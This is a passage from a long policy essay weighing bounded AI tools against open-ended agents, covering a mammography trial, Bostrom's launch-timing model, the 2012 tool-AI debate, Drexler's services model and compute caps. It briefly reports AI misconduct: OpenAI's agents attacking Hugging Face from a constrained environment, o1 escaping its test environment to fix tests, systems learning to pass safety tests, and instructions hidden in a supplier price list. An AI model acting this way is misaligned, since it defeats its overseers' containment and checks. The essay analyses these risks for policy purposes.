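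Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The panel thinks the benefit here was real, since most of the additional cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening, are a stricter test. The rates in the table amount to about 82 women with interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI support was better, and none of these results measures deaths.

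This is a good return, but it isn't convex, so a health service that buys such software is making something closer to a sound bond investment than one of Taleb's speculative bets. Even a perfect program could only find the remaining interval cancers, fewer than two per 1,000 women, and further progress may be slow. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer one gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent, but to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, down from 45.0 percent. Other systems tested on Norwegian data reached almost the same overall accuracy, and the researchers suspect a plateau.

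Convex gains are more likely in scientific discovery, where one success can outweigh thousands of failures. A wrong structure prediction from AlphaFold may waste a laboratory experiment, while a correct one may contribute to a drug that millions of people take. Faster discovery is the larger part of what Aguirre promises, but a screening trial can't show how often such successes occur.

### What a ban would have cost

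In mathematics, general systems have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised programs reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's founders announced AI solutions to frontier proofs in the headline of his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026).

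A law that allowed only narrow systems would have prevented these results, but a ban on open-ended agents would not necessarily have done so. A model that writes a proof and stops is passive, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can test what it wrote. Aguirre explicitly allows general "oracles" that only answer questions. The results in mathematics are therefore another reason to define the bold end of the barbell by boundedness rather than narrowness.

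Using only bounded tools gives up more in software, where agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol now do long tasks by themselves. A bounded tool could write the same code, but people would have to check it before it was used. Suppose a team needs 80 hours to write a program and 20 to check it, and AI cuts the writing to 8 hours. The project then takes 28 hours with the checks and 8 without them, so the team still gets 72 of the 92 hours it could have saved. If a later model cuts the writing to one hour, the project takes 21 hours with the checks and one without, so checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time as AI improves.

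Aguirre's partial answer is to build large systems from several AI components and ordinary software, so that people can follow what the parts pass to each other. That might make checking faster, but it takes more engineering, and a company will pay for that only if it has to check the work anyway.

### Dangerous answers

Bounded tools can still do serious harm. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000, including a known nerve agent. The researchers didn't make any of them.

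The program was narrow and bounded, but the possible loss depended on what people did with its answers, as in Aguirre's example of a virology system. The danger was limited because the ingredients were hard to obtain and the substance was hard to make safely. It was also limited because chemical weapons, though they can kill many people, don't reproduce.

A tool that helped someone design a pathogen could contribute to systemic harm, because pathogens reproduce. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, names this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) among the dangers that could arrive before the most advanced AI. He thinks specialised systems could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons.

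Most of the usual ways to cap a loss don't work here. Limiting the tool's scale helps little if one malicious user with one copy can cause the harm. Having several suppliers gives that user more places to look for a copy. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and Keep The Future Human notes that users can usually strip out the model's safeguards. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough when developers control access, but he wants strict limits on public release, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology.

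The remaining caps are therefore control over who uses the tool and over the physical steps between a design and a weapon. If neither is reliable, a barbell strategy should treat even a narrow tool like an open-ended agent and keep it off the market, which a ban aimed only at agents would not do.

### The flash crash

Programs that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9 percent, much of that within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

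American regulators traced the crash partly to one investment company's program for selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the value of an index. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. For every 10,000 contracts the fast traders exchanged this way, the selling program could sell another 900, although no new buyers had arrived. Other researchers dispute how much this program mattered, but not that automated traders amplified the fall.

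Every program involved was narrow, and the selling program did what its owners had told it to do. It could sell only a fixed number of contracts, but no such limit applied to the programs in combination. Someone who tested each program separately, as most licensing schemes would, might have approved them all.

Outside controls limited the loss. The futures exchange's systems automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level. Investors who had sold at prices closer to that level got nothing back. The loss was partly reversible because a trade is an entry in a record. If interacting programs ran a power grid or set drug doses, nobody could undo a blackout or an overdose. In those settings, the loss has to be limited beforehand, by slowing automatic actions and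 having a person who can run the system by hand.

### One model in many hospitals

A shared model can cause correlated failures even when programmes don't interact. In a hypothetical case, 20 screening programmes each examine 100,000 women a year. Each programme's software has a 5 percent chance per year of developing a fault that makes it miss one extra cancer per 1,000 women. One faulty programme would miss 100 extra cancers in a year.

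If the programmes use 20 independent suppliers, they can expect about 100 extra missed cancers a year in total, and the chance that more than three programmes have a fault in the same year is under 2 percent. If all 20 use the same software, the average is still 100, but there is a 5 percent chance of 2,000 extra missed cancers and a 95 percent chance of none. A long record without errors would be less reassuring if the software were shared, because it would be the record of one product, not of 20.

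Using several suppliers helps only if their products make different mistakes. Systems with similar overall accuracy may miss the same tumours or different ones, so a health service would have to compare them on the same scans. It should also examine how the software changes human review. In MASAI, a tumour the software overlooked would tend to get a low score, so only one radiologist would read the scan. In the comparison of software versions, more than half of interval cancers scored below 10, though some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time.

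*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement from the one in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study. Two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. If the software's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human and machine judgements more independent, but two radiologists still have to read every scan.

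A fault in screening software could also go unnoticed for a long time, because Swedish women usually have 18 months to two years between screenings and the missed cancers appear gradually over that period. A health service could catch a fault sooner by having two radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI. If it had reduced its radiology staff in line with MASAI's 44 percent saving, it would need almost 80 percent more reading time to return to double reading everywhere. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, screening programmes already lack radiologists, which is one reason they want the software.

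The loss in this example is large, but it would not ruin a society. It is capped because each woman can still see a doctor about symptoms and no screening fault spreads from one patient to another. The loss from one model that controlled water supplies, hospital admissions and payments for a whole country would be much harder to cap. So the size of the bold end of the barbell matters, even though each tool in it has its own limits.

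### The cost of waiting

In the ban version, the safe asset is a world without open-ended agents, but Bostrom argues that this world is far from safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and other technologies may threaten everyone's survival. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Refusing the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but leaves the disease untreated.

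His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, their death rate might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch had a probability x of killing everyone at once, it would then raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

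The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Under Bostrom's general formula, launching is better if x is less than 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a launch and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding qualities of life. The next table applies the formula to less extreme cases.

| Years left without a launch | Years left after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Highest acceptable risk |
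|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | Unchanged | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | Unchanged | 33% |
| 50 | 60 | Unchanged | 17% |

In the last row, bounded tools have already added ten years to people's lives, which halves the acceptable risk compared with the row above. As bounded tools do more for medicine, there is less reason to take risks on anything stronger.

But the ban version doesn't have to mean "never", and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose that P, the probability that a launch kills everyone, falls at a steady proportional rate k. If the future isn't discounted, waiting a little longer raises average life expectancy as long as kP + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − P). The left side is mostly the benefit of safer AI. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch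 that would have succeeded. If k is 10 percent a year and the other numbers come from Bostrom's simple model, people should wait until P falls to about 19 percent. If P starts at 50 percent, that takes about nine and a half years.

Nineteen percent is an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's life, and the figure is that high partly because the calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would see individual deaths as a tragedy but not as ruin, since others are born. For that person, the risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. The second row of this table assumes, for illustration, that this risk is 0.1 percent a year and that a successful launch would remove it.

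| What the decision-maker wants to protect | Yearly hazard of waiting | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

Both rows use the same forecast of AI risk. The 30-year difference comes entirely from what counts as ruin.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and acknowledged that he had left out the perspective of humanity's long-term survival. In the comments on the post, he added that he wouldn't argue that the perspective he had used was the correct one.

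The model also overstates the deaths from a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would kill about 200 million of the people now alive in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people are still fairly young. With the real rate, the threshold in the first row would start closer to 6 percent than to 19, though it would rise as those people aged.

Bostrom's more detailed versions often favour reaching the most advanced AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system in a constrained environment. The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this plan because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an environment meant to constrain them. The period of rapid learning could therefore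 also be one of the most dangerous. His model of safety tests also assumes that a very dangerous system will tend to fail them, while METR worries that a system might learn to pass.

### Whether the option stays open

Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But he argues in Keep The Future Human that building AGI too soon would be a worse mistake than waiting too long, because people may not get a second chance. If they wait, they can still build it later, when someone can guarantee that it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. Taleb uses the same reasoning to put survival before returns.

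"Almost everyone" is accurate for a short delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposes roughly a decade of slower development, according to Rodriguez and Cox. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during that decade, and more than 90 percent of those now alive would survive it. Over fifty years, around three billion people would die before they could use the option, though it would still be open to humanity.

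Better medicine would make a long wait for safer AI much less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. He doubts that pre-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. MASAI supports his doubt. It enrolled its first women in 2021 and had its final results in 2026, even though it tested only a new way of reading scans that hospitals were already taking. But a treatment designed by a superintelligence would also need testing, so some of this delay would occur with or without superintelligence.

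Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. People would spend longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI without the help of better systems. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress after the pause would be sudden and harder to control. A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Aguirre's proposal runs this last risk because his temporary ban would never end if nobody could give the guarantee he requires for a system of that kind.

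Aguirre and Bostrom make different assumptions about the probability of ruin, and neither commits to a figure. Aguirre's argument requires the risk to be substantial now and to fall while people wait, with background risks staying low in the meantime. Bostrom tries starting values from 1 to 99 percent. At the low end, he would usually launch at once. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, the best choice in his model is never to launch. That is close to the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he set out to answer. Between those extremes, the speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the risk, and a ban that halted the research along with the agents would cause delay without reducing the risk.

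## Whether tools stay tools

The ban version of the barbell combines a large industry of bounded tools with a ban on open-ended agents. This meets the separation condition only if users don't turn the tools into agents and spending on tools doesn't make agents cheaper to build. Writers on AI safety argued about the first possibility from 2012 to 2019, when general AI systems of either kind barely existed.

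### The debate of 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because he thought it had ignored the difference between tools and agents.

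Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action along with its likely results and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow, adjust or ignore it. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose to have the program display the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought they could separate the steps in nearly all modern software.

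The Singularity Institute hoped to design an agent whose goals were good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before staking everything on it. With a tool, people can read a plan, try part of it and drop it if it fails.

Some critics told him that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what data to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen those steps work as intended. This is sensible engineering, but a tool could become an agent this way without anyone taking a step that looks dangerous.

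Yudkowsky (2012), the institute's co-founder, answered Karnofsky about a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He allowed that Karnofsky might turn out to be right and didn't claim that agents were safer. His main objection was that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The program has to select an explanation, so it needs some model of what the player will understand. A system might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted.

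A system that only displays text can also do harm through the answer it selects. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. By the system's own scoring this is a success, because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

The fault is that the score included the patient's reaction to the answer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers avoid this by scoring advice on what would happen if the client followed it, giving no credit for how the client responds to reading it. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing and harmful. The protein is a different problem, but a laboratory can test it on cells before anyone gives it to a patient. People who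 can't check an argument can sometimes check its result, provided a failed test does only local harm.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software stops at suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without their owners' approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that waits for their approval and overlook the rest, and designers require approval only where it is worthwhile. He was right about this, but his examples are all narrow systems. They show that human approval is often not worth requiring, but not whether general systems can safely do without it.

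### Gwern's two claims

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned the point about cost into a broader case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that a system that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that don't. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because systems learn better when they can choose actions.

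The second claim is easiest to see in a toy problem. Suppose a program has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below it. With randomly chosen points, the program needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. If it chooses the points itself, it needs only ten, because it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time.

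Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. An image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can request more pictures of cats. A robot arm can't learn to grip from a record of random movements, since almost none of them end in a grip. It has to try its best sequence, see what happens and try a better one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never come up in human games.

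He also raises a serious safety concern about tools trained on records of expert behaviour. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so these records contain few examples of what to do after one. Such a tool may work well in routine use and fail badly outside it. He admits that his preferred methods are harder to build and can need much more computing, but he expects them to perform better in the end, by a margin that grows as tasks become harder.

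Much of this is right about training, but the word "action" is broad. Choosing which photograph to study next is an action in the mathematical sense, but it can't move money out of anyone's bank account. AlphaGo played millions of games on a simulated board during training, and its owners could then have used it only to display recommended moves. Drexler relies on this difference between developing a system and using it. A maker of self-driving cars can collect experience from the whole fleet, train one new version centrally and test it before sending it to the cars, so no car has to learn by itself on the road. Gwern's second claim therefore shows that makers of tools will use agents' methods in training, but not that their products must be agents.

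This defence has two limits. First, some skills, such as negotiating, are hard to simulate, so models learn them best by practising with real people and real money. Second, a model that has learned to pursue goals over thousands of steps still has that skill when its owner uses it only to answer questions. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their engineers prefer. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

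### Drexler's services

Drexler's report is the most developed case that society can have very powerful AI without open-ended agents. He calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task and then stops. A translation service takes in a text and returns it in another language. It might translate better than any human, and might need deep knowledge of psychology and geophysics to do so, but optimising it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at translation.

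One of the services develops new ones, either by training a system for aKnewly requested task or by combining existing systems. According to a LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, the collection can then do any task, so it is generally intelligent even if no single service is. Drexler concludes that nobody would have a strong practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, because it would offer nothing that the services didn't already provide.

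He also answers the economic claim. Markets and battlefields reward fast reactions, so people will hand tactical decisions to AI despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people can evaluate advice about them, so he sees little pressure to hand those to AI.

If Drexler is right, bounded tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. But he doesn't think tools and agents would stay separate by themselves. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He thinks somebody probably will build one, given how many people want to, unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that several services working together might behave like an agent that nobody designed.

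Karnofsky had come to a similar view. Some people told him that a programmer would release an agent to gain power over rivals. He answered that someone so reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Neither defender of tools thought that useful tools would make restrictions on agents unnecessary.

### Turning a chat model into an agent

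A wholesaler's purchasing clerk uses a general chat model to decide what to order. She pastes in the stock figures, asks a question, reads the answer and places the order herself. The model is a bounded tool, because nothing happens unless she acts. Her employer then makes four changes (the costs are rough guesses for a small company).

| What the company adds | What it costs | Which safeguard goes |
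|---|---|---|
| A loop: a short program sends each answer back to the model and asks for the next step | An afternoon of programming, and about $2 of computing for a run of 200 answers | The clerk no longer reads every answer before the next one |
| A memory: the program saves notes and adds them to later questions | Almost nothing for storage, somewhat more for longer inputs | The model no longer starts afresh each time |
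| Tools: functions that read the stock database, email suppliers and place orders | Several weeks of an engineer's time to connect and test them | An answer can now have effects without a person carrying it out |
| A goal: "keep the warehouse stocked as cheaply as possible" | One sentence | Nobody chooses the individual tasks, and the work has no natural end |

After the first change, a mistake in the sales forecast can affect the choice of supplier and then the draft order. The clerk may not spot it, since she sees only the draft. The memory makes mistakes last longer. If the model wrongly records on Monday that a supplier has closed, every order that week may avoid that supplier. Someone outside the company could also hide an instruction in a price list, and the program might save it.

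The company's losses are still limited while the clerk places the orders. Once the program can place them, the company can lose as much as its credit with its suppliers allows, plus whatever harm the emails do. Giving the program a goal then removes the last point at which a person would ordinarily have checked its work because, unlike answering a question, keeping a warehouse stocked is a task that never ends.

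The model is the same at the end as at the beginning, so an inspector who examined only the model would find no difference between the tool and the agent. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from executing, but if they can easily leave out execution, someone else can easily add it back.

The third change matters most, because a model with a loop, a memory and a goal but no tools can only produce a long document, while a model with purchasing rights can waste money in a single step. A company that wants to keep its tools bounded should therefore control permissions first. Permissions can be wider than they look. A program allowed only to read web pages can often submit forms too, and it can send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

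Converting a tool into an agent is easy only if the model can already stay on task over many steps. A model that lost track of its task after ten steps would make a useless purchasing agent, however many functions the engineer connected. Developers have already trained models on long tasks, so the wholesaler doesn't have to build that ability itself.

### Why a company would remove the clerk

The company might convert its tool in stages, keeping the clerk's approval at first and dropping it when it began to look like a waste of time. Suppose the system suggests 20,000 orders a year and each review costs $2 of her time. She corrects one suggestion in 200, and each correction saves $100 on average. By these invented figures, the company spends $40,000 a year on reviews and saves $10,000, so an accountant would recommend ending them.

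Now suppose that one suggestion in 100,000 would cost the company $1 million, and that she would catch it. This adds $10 to the average value of a review, so the reviews are a bargain. But such a suggestion comes up only once in five years on average, and about 82 percent of years contain none. The company is in the same position as CalPERS, the pension fund that cancelled its crash insurance shortly before a crash.

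This is a stronger version of Gwern's economic claim. Companies may give up human approval even where keeping it would be profitable, because the evidence available to them doesn't include rare disasters.

### How far companies have gone

Companies are moving quickly towards agents, with little measured profit so far. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37 percent.

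These figures only partly support Gwern. If agents were clearly worth more than tools, more of the firms adopting them should have seen an effect on earnings. The effect may not have appeared yet, since reorganising a large company takes years, or firms may be adopting agents because others are. Either way, they didn't wait for proof of profit. Firms would therefore lose little measured income if a ban made them give up agents now, but disappointing results alone are unlikely to make them do so.

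AI developers report much heavier use, though these are their own figures about products they sell. Anthropic says that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind that figure. Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The code figure is weaker evidence about agents, because a bounded tool could also write most of a company's code if engineers checked it.

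OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed it, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So even the companies that have gone furthest in automating research still partly supervise much of the work.

Drexler's forecast has been more accurate than it might seem. He expected many agents with bounded tasks and doubted the value of general agents that modify themselves. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, the sort of decision he thought they would keep. But a developer whose models lead a quarter of the work on their own successors is getting closer to the kind of system he thought nobody would need.

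The motive is unlikely to weaken. Aguirre points out that the world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and that AI companies hope to capture a significant part of it by replacing workers. Companies can compete for a worker's whole wage by selling an agent that replaces the worker, rather than for part of it by selling a tool that makes the worker faster.

### Whether tools pay for agents

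Even if nobody converted a tool into an agent, a successful tool industry might make agents cheaper to build. Taleb's investor can add the winnings from a speculative bet to his cash, but in the ban version, success at the bold end could weaken the safe end.

How much it does so depends on how much tools and agents have in common. Drexler published his report in early 2019, when developers mostly trained a separate model for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, large general models that developers can adapt cheaply to almost any task. It compares two imaginary worlds. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, building a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

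The essay uses these numbers to explain why automation might arrive suddenly, but they also show how much tool companies might subsidize agents. If agents are one more adaptation of the same general model, then once tool companies have paid the $999 billion, anyone who wanted to break a ban on agents could build one for $1 billion instead of $1 trillion.

Tools and agents share other inputs too. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre expects a tool industry to need huge amounts of specialised hardware even with legal caps on computing, and the same chips could run agents. When the wholesaler's clerk corrects a suggested order, she creates an example of a good purchasing decision, which could help train a system to replace her. Engineers who learn to connect tools to databases also learn most of what they need to connect agents.

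Agents could also use the tools directly. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post from 2024, gives the example of an agent that plans badly but can consult a model that plans well. Without such models, the first agents would be about as effective as a person with little influence and poor judgement, and people could learn from their failures. If planning tools come first, the first agents will be much more capable. The author considers promoting tools while restricting agents, which is the ban version, but expects people to build agents anyway. He therefore suggests it might be better to speed up agents and slow down planning tools.

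His conclusion follows only if the ban fails, because a ban that held would leave no agents for improved planning tools to help. If the ban collapsed after ten years, new agents could draw on a decade of improvements in tools, much as Bostrom fears that hardware would accumulate during a pause. The advice to speed up agents is also out of date, because developers have since built agents and planning models together, often from the same underlying model. The gap between them is small in 2026, and a ban would immediately start to widen it.

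A society could reduce the subsidy from tools to agents by favouring narrow tools. Systems like AlphaFold need so little computing that a laboratory buying them contributes very little to the cost of a general agent. Narrowness is a fairly good guide to how little a system's success would help someone build an agent, though a poor guide to whether the system itself is dangerous. However, favouring narrow tools would mean giving up much of the benefit of general models that only answer questions, which are among the most useful bounded tools but share the most with agents.

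A compromise may be possible, since general models cost more to run than specialised ones. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will adapt a general model to one task and then compress it as far as they can. If they gave customers only the compressed version, a customer who wanted to turn a translation program into an agent would have much less to work with. Developers would still have the original models, so the danger would be concentrated in a few firms. Those firms would be easier to watch than millions of customers, but a fault in one firm's general model could carry over to every tool made from it.

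### Building tools that stay bounded

Engineers have proposed several ways to make it harder for AI tools to become agents. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to remove agency from the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to act in it or please its users. The paper presents only a design, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

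If it worked, it would deal with much of Yudkowsky's worry about tools that mislead their users, but it wouldn't by itself prevent conversion. The wholesaler could ask a perfectly honest Scientist AI which order was most likely to keep costs down, and connect the answer to its purchasing account. The loop, the memory, the permissions and the goal would all come from outside the model.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to guard agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. As with Aguirre's guarantees, the threshold would have to be lower the more actions the agent took. For irreversible harm, the threshold would have to be so low that no one could check whether the estimates were accurate. This use also assumes that people are running agents, so it would suit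 a licensing system better than a ban.

Aguirre's composite systems, built from several AI models and ordinary software, would put the limits between components, so that none came close to being a general agent. The wholesaler could have one model forecast sales and another compare suppliers, while a conventional program drafted the order and the clerk approved it. None of the models would have the password to the purchasing account. Drexler adds several controls that don't require anyone to understand what happens inside a model. Developers can limit the information a component receives, restart it from a saved copy so that it keeps nothing from earlier work, and have independent systems check its proposals. These controls would restore much of what the wholesaler gave up when it added the loop and the memory.

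Simple systems under close human control already exist, such as the breast-screening software in the Swedish trial, which left the decisions to radiologists. A composite system as capable as a general agent and still under close human control is only a proposal. Organizations using one would have to keep paying people to oversee it despite pressure to cut costs, and testing each component separately wouldn't reveal what the components might do together.

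Formal guarantees could help keep some limits in place even if people tire of enforcing them. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and the program that passes a model's orders to a purchasing account can be short. They could prove that it never passes on an order above $5,000, or more than $20,000 of orders in a day. The proof would hold whatever the model proposed, so even without understanding the model, the company would know the most it could lose through that account in a day, much like the capped loss in Taleb's barbell strategy.

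Aguirre hopes for much more, including proofs about AI models themselves. He suggests that the American government pay for a programme on the scale of Apollo to develop such proofs, build security features into AI chips and rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. None of that exists on the scale he has in mind. Karnofsky's essay includes a warning about such proofs from a commenter, Wei Dai. After decades of proving that their systems are secure, cryptographers still find that a proof was mistaken or used the wrong definition of "secure". "Doesn't seek power" is much harder to define than a spending limit, and a proof that used the wrong definition could encourage people to trust a system they should have kept bounded.

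Even a correct proof about the program around a model protects only people who use that program. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can require every customer to use the program and its limits, but if customers can download the model, any of them needs only an afternoon to write a new loop without those limits.

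## Who can hold the restraint in place

The last of the five conditions for a barbell is that one party controls how much goes to each side. An investor can decide alone to keep 90 percent of her money in cash, and she doesn't lose that cash when other people's speculations fail. Nobody has that kind of control over AI. Many companies and governments decide separately what to build, and if the worst fears about open-ended agents are right, a failure by any one company or government could ruin everyone.

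Suppose ten developers run open-ended agents, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of causing ruin (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one causes ruin in a given year is about 4.9 percent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 4.4 percent. That developer gives up all its income from these agents to remove about a tenth of the danger, and it may remove less if its customers move to the other nine.

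### Firms, countries and coalitions

A company that stops its agents can repair its systems, and the agents do no damage in the meantime, but it can't make its rivals wait. A government can stop all the companies in its territory at once, so none loses customers to a domestic competitor, though foreign competitors remain.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky declined to recommend in 2012. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A rival that caught up wouldn't necessarily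 have built anything ruinous, since nobody knows how far today's best systems are from superintelligence.

Some governments have influence well beyond their borders because so few companies make advanced chips. Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Under his plan, the American government would first ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop its largest training runs. It would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. He still thinks at least the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, because outsiders have rarely stopped a major power from developing a technology it badly wanted.

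### Caps on computing

Aguirre wants to limit the computation behind an AI system because regulators can measure it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation of the kind AI chips perform. He would start by capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used for a system when he wrote in March 2025. A running system could use no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to the output of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training cap in 116 days.

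The count includes all the computing that contributed to a model's answers. If a company trains a large model and then uses its output to train a small one, the small model's total includes the computing for both. A developer therefore couldn't evade the cap by building an illegal model and selling a compressed version.

But a cap on computing still allows open-ended agents. A model far below the limit can run in a loop with a company's passwords, like the wholesaler's purchasing system. Aguirre calls the cap "a somewhat blunt tool", since computing is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. He uses it to prevent superintelligence and relies on licences and liability for the agents below it. Everyone who helped make or host a dangerous agent would be liable for the harm and would have to divide the bill. A judge could also order a company to stop before any harm occurred.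 Aguirre would start with liability because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force.

Better methods also weaken any fixed cap. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would do after five years what once took almost 10²⁹, so regulators would have to cut the cap to about 10²⁵ to keep it equally strict. Chips are getting cheaper too, so the rules would have to cover smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. His proposal is therefore mainly a way to gain time, and he concedes that a limit on computing wouldn't be useful for very long if the trend in image recognition also held for the most capable systems.

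### Controls built into chips

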